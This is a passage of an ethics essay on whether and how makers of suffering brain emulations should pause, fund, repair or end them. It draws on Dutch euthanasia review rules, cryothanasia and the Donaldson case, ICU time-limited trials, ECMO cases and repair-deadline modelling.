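Protecting future emulations is sometimes a reason to continue tests that cause suffering. If 600 days of suffering in tests would save 1,000 later emulations from 30 days each, the tests prevent fifty times as much suffering as they cause. But those later emulations will exist only if the makers start them, so the makers can protect them without making anyone suffer, by not starting any until they have fixed the fault some other way. An emulation may choose to stay and help, as some dying patients volunteer for drug trials that are unlikely to help them, but its makers should not make that choice for it.

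### Pausing as an alternative

An emulation paused for thirty years would not feel any time pass. If it was in agony when paused, its next experience would be of being either repaired or still in agony. The pause brings no feeling of relief, so its value depends on what happens when it ends.

If the makers know of a repair and expect it soon, a pause seems to pass the Dutch test for a reasonable alternative easily. The suffering stops at once and the emulation doesn't feel the wait, so it could hardly object that a repair three months away would come too late. The request may well fail in such a case.

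If nobody knows of a repair, a pause offers only a chance of one. Meanwhile, the emulation's partner grows old or dies, and the world it knew disappears. Someone else, who might be incompetent or cruel, decides when to restart it and whether the fault is gone. In the units of the earlier example, a 10% chance of a repaired life worth 40 is worth 4. A 1% chance that someone runs the emulation in agony for 500 years, with each year counting as 2, subtracts 10. The numbers are invented, but an emulation that trusts nobody with its saved state has an understandable reason to want the state deleted.

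The Dutch euthanasia review committees (RTE) require the patient to experience the suffering. A doctor may not normally perform euthanasia on someone who no longer suffers, for example because the illness has caused an irreversible coma, even if the family finds the patient's condition degrading. Taken alone, this rule would let makers block any request by pausing the emulation and pointing out that it no longer suffers.

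Section 4.8 of the 2026 code makes an exception that largely prevents this. Doctors could reverse a medication-induced coma by stopping the medication, but the patient would then probably suffer. The committees consider it inhumane to wake a patient only to confirm that the suffering is unbearable. The doctor may carry out euthanasia if the patient asked for it before the coma, orally or in writing. A paused emulation closely resembles this patient, since its makers caused the pause, can reverse it, and expect the agony to return.

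The resemblance ends if a repair becomes available. The exception was made because waking the emulation would bring the suffering back, and a repair removes that reason. The makers should repair the saved state and wake the emulation if it agreed to this beforehand.

An emulation should also put its wishes in writing before a pause. The committees require a written directive if a patient falls into a reversible coma before agreeing on euthanasia with the doctor. They also note that an independent doctor's report usually stays valid for days or weeks, not months, and only while the patient's circumstances stay much the same. A paused emulation's condition doesn't change, even over decades, but its prospects of repair might, so someone would have to review those again.

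Palliative sedation is the closest thing in ordinary medicine to pausing an emulation. Doctors keep a dying patient unconscious until death, and the RTE say this is possible only if the patient has about two weeks or less to live. Patients who refuse it because they want to stay lucid can still get euthanasia. An emulation could similarly argue that a pause takes away its conscious life and gives nothing in return.

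That argument is strong for an indefinite pause but weaker if the makers have a good repair, because sedation ends in death and this pause would end in recovery. Some Dutch patients also accept sedation on the condition that the doctor will perform euthanasia if, for instance, they still show signs of suffering. The committees want them to state the conditions explicitly in advance. An emulation willing to be paused could also state its conditions in advance.

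Whatever the assessors decide about ending an emulation, its makers should pause it as soon as it competently asks them to. Canada's safeguards normally take at least 90 days. If the assessors needed ten two-hour conversations, the emulation could be paused the rest of the time and suffer for 20 hours instead of 2,160. But a wish that had lasted 90 days on the calendar would then have lasted less than a day for the emulation, so the assessors might have to run it somewhat longer to find out whether the wish is settled.

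### Cryothanasia and the Donaldson case

People who sign up for cryonics already hope to pause their lives until medicine can revive and cure them, so they arrange for a company to cool their bodies to −196°C after death. Minerva and Sandberg (2017), in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, consider patients who would like the process to start before their disease destroys the brain. They call this "cryothanasia" and argue that it differs morally from euthanasia because it is meant to pause a life rather than end it. In their view, it could be legal even where euthanasia is not.

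Minerva and Sandberg argue that euthanasia aims to end suffering and that death is an unwanted side effect, which a doctor should remove if possible. Critics reply that revival is so unlikely that the patient is simply dying. Minerva and Sandberg answer that the gamble is rational when the good years the patient gives up, divided by the good years they might gain, come to less than the chance of success. With a 1% chance of gaining 80 years, a patient should give up less than 0.8 years. The paper gives the figure as 8 years, which doesn't follow from its rule. Buben (2023), in *Dying to Live*, also defends cryothanasia as a last resort for terminal brain diseases, while admitting that revival is not very likely.

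The case for pausing is in one way stronger for an emulation than for a patient who would be frozen. Nobody has ever revived a frozen person, but restarting a saved program is routine, so the only doubt is about the repair. An emulation in unbearable pain also gives up no good years by being paused. But Minerva and Sandberg are defending patients who want to be paused, while the makers of an emulation would be using the argument against someone who wants to be ended. Even if it can be wrong to forbid a pause, it may not be right to insist on one. Minerva and Sandberg themselves describe cryothanasia as "a radical surrender of control to future generations", and someone may reasonably refuse to surrender that much.

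The best-known legal case is that of Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician and software scientist in California. In 1988 doctors diagnosed Donaldson with a malignant brain tumour that they could not remove and expected to be fatal by August 1993. Donaldson wanted to be frozen before the tumour destroyed too much brain tissue, and asked the courts to protect the people who would help. Donaldson's lawyers, Ashwoth and Epstein, argued in their appeal brief, *The Donaldson Case*, that freezing would be fruitless if Donaldson had to wait for a natural death.

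In *Donaldson v. Lungren* (1992), the California Court of Appeal wrote that Donaldson "wishes to die in order to live". The judges expressed sympathy but found no constitutional right to be frozen before death or to have help with suicide. Patients may refuse treatment that keeps them alive, but the judges distinguished this from deliberately causing a death. Pommer (1993) replied in *Donaldson v. Van de Kamp* that courts could allow freezing before death in some circumstances by balancing the patient's interests against the state's, though legislation might work better.

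The tumour then went into remission. Minerva and Sandberg report that Donaldson was frozen in 2006, some fourteen years after the judgment. Donaldson's request was reasonable given what the doctors had said, but their forecast was badly wrong. By 2019 some patients also had a legal route, and Fight Aging!'s *First Cryopreservation Following Use of Assisted Death Legislation in California* (2019) announced the first such case.

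Much of the legal difficulty would not arise for a paused emulation. California defined death as the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, or of all brain function, and the judges thought Donaldson would meet that definition once frozen. Pausing an emulation is reversible by design, but deleting its last saved state would resemble what the judges refused to allow.

The status of a paused person would still need to be settled. Pommer quotes questions that California's health department raised in another cryonics case in 1992. The department asked whether frozen people should count as dead or belong to a separate category of "suspended" people, and what would happen to their property if somebody revived them. The judges left these questions to future officials, confident that those officials would be wiser. Anyone who pauses an emulation needs answers beforehand, because the emulation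 cannot look after its own interests while paused.

### Who should pay

Cryonics patients pay for their own preservation. Buben puts the price of preserving a whole body at Alcor, the best-known company, at $200,000, which many people cover with life insurance at a few dollars a day. This would be a poor model for a faulty emulation, because the emulation did not cause the fault and may own nothing, since the original person's property has probably gone to the heirs. The developer chose to start the emulation and learns from it, so the developer should pay for its care, storage and repair.

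Storage would probably be the cheapest of the three. Suppose the saved state needs 20 bytes for each of 50 trillion synapses, about the number in Lu and colleagues' network. That comes to 1,000 terabytes. At $1 per terabyte per month, roughly what cloud companies have charged for archives, one copy would cost $12,000 a year. A fund of $600,000 that earned 2% above inflation could pay for this indefinitely. A more detailed model might need a hundred times as much space, though storage will probably get cheaper.

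Care costs more, because it includes running the emulation at a speed it can tolerate, relieving its symptoms, and giving it somewhere decent to live and people to talk to. Spending on repair has no natural limit. It would be unreasonable to require a developer to spend everything it has on a search that may never succeed, but it should pay for a thorough investigation, including the independent modellers who check its work. A developer that won't pay for a repair can't use the prospect of that repair as a reason to refuse the request.

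Later emulations could contribute too, because they benefit from what the makers learned. A fee on every successful emulation could support the early ones that went wrong, much as a small US tax on each vaccine dose compensates the few people whom vaccines injure. This wouldn't compensate anyone for being kept alive against their will, but it would stop the costs from falling on the people who were harmed.

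Pausing an emulation can weaken its developer's motivation to repair it, because the developer no longer faces its complaints or the constant embarrassment of its agony, and keeping it paused costs only $12,000 a year. The emulation's representative should therefore be able to see the research budget and object if the repair work stops.

### If the developer fails

A long wait may outlast the developer. James Bedford, who in 1967 became the first person to be frozen, is now in Alcor's care because the organisation that first looked after him no longer exists. But in the 1970s, several frozen bodies in a vault at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, thawed after the operator ran out of money.

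European Union law already requires governments to ensure that the welfare of laboratory animals does not suffer if a laboratory loses its authorisation. An emulation should have at least this protection. Before anyone starts one, the developer should put enough money for its care and storage into a trust that creditors cannot touch, and name another institution that has agreed to take over. A bankrupt company must never be able to sell an emulation's saved state to the highest bidder.

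Storing an emulation's saved state in several archives protects it if one burns down or goes bankrupt, but someone could restart the emulation from any of them. An emulation that hopes for a repair might want five archives, while one that fears misuse might want only one. The developer should let the emulation choose, keep a record of every copy, and let someone outside the company check that record.

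If the developer fails and nobody takes over the research, the emulation has little reason to keep waiting, and the assessors should reconsider its request to be ended. If it has never asked to be ended, its makers should not end it merely because the money has run out. If the assessors have already granted its request, the staff should carry it out before they leave, while they still know where all the copies are.

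## Setting a deadline for the repair

An emulation might agree to wait for a repair if it knew when the wait would end. Without an agreed date, the reasons for waiting this month will still apply next month, and nobody has to admit that the repair has failed. Doctors in intensive care face a similar problem with patients whose recovery is uncertain, and some deal with it by setting a date in advance.

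### Time-limited trials in intensive care

In a time-limited trial, doctors agree with a patient, or more often with the family, to use life support for a fixed period and then judge how the patient has responded. *Defining the Time-limited Trial for Patients with Critical Illness* (Kruser, Ashana and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that an American Thoracic Society committee reached partly by surveying 100 people, most of them doctors. The doctors and family choose the signs of success beforehand, such as whether the patient can breathe without the ventilator. When the period ends, they can keep aiming for recovery, switch to comfort care or extend the trial.

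The idea goes back to 1983, when a US presidential commission argued that doctors can safely rule out a benefit from a treatment only after they have tried it and seen it fail. Predictions made at the start can be badly wrong. *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine* (Rußwurm, 2025) cites a study in which doctors gave a group of patients with obstructive lung disease a 10% chance of survival, and 40% survived.

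Chang, Neville and colleagues (2021) ran the main study of the method, *Evaluation of Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*. They trained staff at three public hospitals in Los Angeles County to offer time-limited trials by default when a very ill patient might not benefit from intensive care. They compared 113 patients from before the training with 96 from after it. Doctors named signs of improvement in 21% of the family meetings observed before the training and 88% afterwards. The median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days, and the share of patients on ventilators fell from 86% to 73%. About 58% of patients died in hospital in both periods.

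The median stay fell from 10.1 to 7.4 days among patients who died, and hardly changed among survivors. Rußwurm takes these results to suggest that trials can identify the patients who would not benefit from more treatment. That may be right, but with about a hundred patients in each group, the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference in death rates. The training also moved the first family meeting from around day five to day one, so talking earlier, rather than setting a deadline, might explain much of the effect. Better evidence may take a while, as *Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial* describes a pilot with 40 emergency clinicians, mainly to find out whether the method is practical in emergency care.

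Doctors use formal time-limited trials unevenly. Moy, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Use of Time-Limited Trials in Patients With Acute Respiratory Failure*, followed 176 patients on ventilators at one American hospital. Only 36 had a trial, typically of three days, and half of the 18 senior doctors never took part in one. Of the patients who had a trial, 81% died or went to a hospice, against 42% of the others. The trial patients were older and had more illnesses to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that the trials did harm.

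Without a formal limit, the wait tends to keep getting longer. *Time-Limited Trials* (Lonergan, Machin and colleagues) reports interviews with 18 doctors and nurses in the north-west of England, whose views on how long to wait for a response ranged from one to ten days. One doctor said that time snowballs "and it becomes another day and another day". Even an agreed limit can be missed. *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and completing time-limited trials in critical care* (Bruce, Liang and colleagues), based on interviews with 30 clinicians in Houston, reports that trials went unfinished because someone asked for more time, or because the staff changed shifts and lost track of the plan. It helped if the goals were clear and one person was responsible for finishing the trial.

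How long a trial should last depends mostly on how quickly evidence comes in. Rußwurm reports a study that found four days best for patients with advanced solid tumours, while *When and for Whom Does Intensive Care Unit Admission Change the Prognosis* allows up to 12 days for some blood cancers. For patients over 80, forecasts stop improving after about day seven, with roughly 30% uncertainty left. An emulation's deadline could likewise be set for when its makers expect the results that would change the forecast, though some doubt will remain whenever it comes.

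A deadline also doesn't guarantee agreement about what to do when it passes. *Between doing everything or letting go* (Ten and Tsai, 2026) describes a young man, a composite of several real patients, who shows no meaningful neurological recovery after a week's trial of treatment. His parents come to accept comfort care, but his wife asks how stopping can respect someone who always talked about their future. Unlike this patient, an emulation can say what it wants.

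### ECMO and the bridge to nowhere

ECMO machines do the work of the heart and lungs by pumping blood out of the body, adding oxygen and pumping it back. Doctors use them as a bridge until the patient recovers or receives a transplant or an implanted heart pump. Sometimes none of these is possible, and the patient would die without the machine. Doctors call this a "bridge to nowhere". *Extracorporeal cardiopulmonary resuscitation dissemination and integration with organ preservation in the USA* points out that some of these patients are awake and able to make their own decisions. Hospitals therefore need to plan for this situation before they start the machine.

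Advisory Board's *ECMO can save lives. It can also become a 'bridge to nowhere.'* summarises Melissa Bailey's reporting for Kaiser Health News, including the case of a 17-year-old boy in Boston who was on ECMO while he waited for new lungs. He did homework and texted his friends. After two months his doctors found an untreatable cancer, which ruled out the transplant. Some of them wanted to stop ECMO, while others thought he still had a good life in the unit. They and his family decided not to replace the machine's oxygenator, which clogs every week or two. The oxygenator failed gradually over a week, and he died.

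Robert Truog, the bioethicist who described the case, said that this way the doctors didn't feel they were choosing the moment of his death. That is understandable, but an emulation's makers shouldn't do the same by letting a server contract run out, because the emulation would suffer until the contract ended and its saved copies would still exist afterward.

The other patient, Philip Ayoub, could have had an implanted heart pump, but he was unsure whether he wanted it for so long that he became ineligible. He spent two months on the machine, with night terrors and post-traumatic stress. An emulation can also lose options through delay, for instance if the brain slices deteriorate or the only engineer who understands the fault leaves the company.

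Some doctors don't think they have to stop life support just because a patient can never come off it. In Advisory Board's *ECMO can prolong patients' lives—but is it always the right choice?*, Truog considers a boy on ECMO who can text his friends, and asks why doctors shouldn't continue until it becomes impossible or "he or his family tell us to stop". This is a good question about the boy, but an emulation that asks to be ended has already told its makers to stop.

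A long wait does not prove that a patient won't recover, either. *Expert consensus statement on venovenous extracorporeal membrane oxygenation ECMO for COVID-19* advises against withdrawing ECMO merely because it has gone on for long, since some patients' lungs have recovered after more than 60 days. *Extended use of extra corporeal membrane oxygenation as bridge to lung transplantation* (Skansebo, Broomé and colleagues, 2020) reports on two patients who waited over 200 days for a transplant, one of whom survived long-term. So besides a date, a plan should name the events that would end the wait early, as the cancer did for the boy in Boston, and the evidence that would justify going on.

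### "Not now" for patients under 25

The Dutch psychiatrists who called for a pause in April 2026 proposed that a whole group of patients wait. In *Jongeren met een euthanasieverzoek op grond van psychisch lijden* ("Young people with a euthanasia request because of mental suffering"), Zinkstok, van Gurp and others advise colleagues to answer such requests with *nu niet*, or "not now". The doctor takes the wish to die seriously but does not act on it yet. Meanwhile, doctor and patient keep discussing the wish, look into the reasons for it and review the treatment.

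The Euthanasia Expertise Centre received 10 psychiatric requests from people under 24 in 2012 and 74 in 2020. Doctors reported one psychiatric euthanasia of someone under 30 in 2016, and 30 such cases in 2024.

Zinkstok and colleagues give several reasons to wait. The brain keeps developing until about 25 or 30, and a treatment that failed at one stage may work at a later one. Young people's friendships, studies and work are less settled, so their circumstances can improve a lot. Friends and social media may reinforce the idea that death is the only way out. Zinkstok and colleagues are also doubtful about judging young patients by their past treatment, because they have often had only a few years of it, and much of that was aimed at preventing suicide in the next crisis rather than at lasting recovery.

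The essay rejects a fixed age limit, offers 25 as a rough guide and leaves the length of the wait to be decided case by case. News reports made the proposal sound stricter. *Meer jongeren kiezen voor euthanasie wegens psychisch lijden in Nederland* (Aerts, 2026), a Belgian newspaper interview, describes it as putting requests on hold until the age of 25. The psychiatrist interviewed, Kirsten Catthoor, prefers a legal minimum age of around 25 to 28.

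The most serious objection is that people who won't recover have to wait along with those who will. Zinkstok and colleagues don't estimate how many would recover by 25. They concede that the law does not require certainty, and that it can seem inhumane to make someone wait indefinitely once no reasonable treatment is left. Long waiting lists and poor care contribute to the hopelessness, as they also admit, and it is hard to ask a 19-year-old to wait for treatment that the health service can't provide.

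Deciding the length of the wait case by case is fairer than setting a fixed age, but it could leave a patient with no date at all. "Not now" would be easier to accept if the doctor also said when they would decide again and what would count as a reason to say yes.

One could propose a similar rule for early emulations, because some of them may turn out to be repairable. The argument about short treatment histories would apply well, since a new emulation has hardly any treatment history. The argument about development mostly would not apply. Zinkstok and colleagues suggest that a period of waiting can itself be a reasonable alternative to euthanasia, which makes some sense for patients who may mature out of their despair. But if an emulation of a sixty-year-old suffers because of a wrong setting, further maturing will not correct it.

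### Terms for an emulation

An emulation's deadline would differ from one in intensive care, where the doctors are testing a treatment they already have. The makers would be testing their own research. They should therefore write down what they intend to achieve, and the emulation should agree to it. The terms might look like this for an emulation that lives in constant dread:

| Term | What the agreement could say |
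|---|---|
| Repair | The makers will correct the strength of one class of synapses in the fear circuits of this instance |
| Success | For 30 days in a row, the emulation rates its dread at a level it has said it can live with |
| Milestone | By an agreed date, changing those synapses in a short test clearly reduces the dread |
| Early end | The wait ends if the makers stop work for two months, or if the images turn out to lack the necessary detail |
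| Relief | The makers provide the best symptom relief they have, and pause the emulation whenever it asks |
| Speed | The deadline is in subjective time, with a separate limit in calendar time |
| Reviewer | An outside modeller and a psychiatrist, whom the makers neither choose nor pay |
| Deadline | Without success, a named person ends the emulation and deletes every copy within a week, unless it asks to continue |

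The repair has to be specific enough that the makers can tell if it has failed. Work on "improving emotional stability" could go on forever, but after correcting a particular class of synapses, the makers can check whether the emulation still feels dread. They should judge success by the emulation's own reports, backed by measurements in case the repair has only stopped it from complaining.

The last row matters most because it determines what happens if everyone hesitates. In intensive care, treatment usually continues when people hesitate. Here the agreement should make ending the emulation the default, provided the assessors have already found its request valid. Otherwise the makers could gain another year just by failing to hold the meeting. The emulation can still change its mind on the last day.

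The decision to extend the deadline should also be the emulation's. In the Houston interviews, requests for more time were a problem partly because the person asking is often not the patient. Similarly, if the makers ask for six more months, the emulation has to live through them.

The acceptable length of the wait depends on whether the emulation agrees to it. An emulation may choose to wait several years for a speculative repair, just as a patient may volunteer for a long experimental treatment. If others impose the wait, the repair should have to meet the Dutch test for a reasonable alternative, which in practice means that it has a good record and will be ready soon.

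### Where the deadline falls in the worked example

In the earlier example, the fault had an even chance of being repairable, and a repairable fault took five years to repair on average. Waiting stopped being worthwhile once the chance that the fault was repairable fell to 0.25. The table shows how that chance falls over time if no repair comes. The last column gives the average benefit, in good years of life, of agreeing at the start to stop at each point.

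| Years without a repair | Chance that the fault is repairable | Chance of a repair by then | Benefit of a deadline here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 16% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 28% | 4.3 |
| 5.5 | 0.25 | 33% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 43% | 3.0 |
| 14 | 0.06 | 47% | 0.1 |

The best deadline is 5.5 years, but a four-year deadline gives the emulation only about three months less good life on average, so the choice between four and five years does not need long debate. Having no deadline is much worse. With a deadline of fourteen years, the whole benefit of waiting is gone, and with a later one the emulation would do better to end its life at the start.

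A milestone can bring the decision forward. Suppose the milestone is to ease the dread in a short test by the end of year two. Of 1,000 emulations that started out like this one, 835 would still be waiting then, 335 with repairable faults and 500 with unrepairable ones. If the makers reach the milestone for 80% of the repairable faults and 20% of the others, 368 emulations pass, of which 268 are repairable. An emulation that passes therefore has a 73% chance of having a repairable fault. For one that fails, the chance is 14%, well below 25%, so it should stop three and a half years earlier than it otherwise would.

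Starting from 73% after a success, the formula would allow over ten more years of waiting if nothing else happened. The makers and the emulation should therefore agree on the next milestone as soon as they reach one, and not treat one good result as permission to wait another decade.

Running the emulation faster brings the deadline forward, as before, and relieving its symptoms pushes it back. If relief makes each year half as bad from the start, the deadline moves from 5.5 years to 9.7.

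### Signs of endless postponement

A deadline is most likely to fail because the makers announce a new fix shortly before it. Each new fix may be a sincere and sensible idea, so the pattern is hard for the makers to notice, but it shows up in the record. Suppose the makers have announced one fix a year and given each a 25% chance of working within the year. If those estimates were right, eight fixes in a row would fail for only about one emulation in ten. After eight failures, the reviewer should suspect that the estimates were too high rather than that the makers were unlucky.

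A rigid deadline would sometimes be a mistake, because a breakthrough can come in the last week. The reviewer could recommend an extension if the new fix has already worked in an animal emulation with a similar fault, or in some other test that the makers did not design for the occasion. The extension needs its own end date, and the earlier failures should still count in the new forecast. The emulation should have to consent unless the repair is finished and only needs a few weeks of safety checks. In that case, Dutch assessors would probably turn down the request anyway, so a single short extension without consent is defensible, though a second one for the same repair would be a bad sign.

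Changes in staff or ownership can have the same effect as a new fix. A new head of research, or a company that buys the developer, may want to start over with another two years. But the deadline should not be reset, because the emulation has been there the whole time.

Makers can also miss a milestone and then rewrite it. "The dread falls by half" becomes "we identify the circuit that causes the dread", and then "we narrow down the candidate circuits". The later versions track the makers' progress and no longer require the emulation to feel any better. Medical researchers do something similar even when they have publicly registered their plans. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes as planned. Many had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The reviewer should therefore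 keep the original agreement and compare every progress report with it, and the emulation should have a copy of the agreement.

The reviewer's independence depends a good deal on who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories instead had auditors who were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone, but an emulation's reviewer could work under all the same conditions.

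The developer should pay into a fund before it starts the emulation, and an outside body should use that fund to hire the reviewer. A reviewer who depended on the developer could declare a promising repair a failure if the developer wanted to be rid of the emulation. The fee should be the same however long the wait lasts, because a reviewer on a monthly fee would earn more from every extension. It would also help to publish the reviewer's past decisions next to what the developers in those cases had asked for. If the reviewer has agreed with the developers in all of the last twenty cases, the next emulation should ask for a different reviewer.
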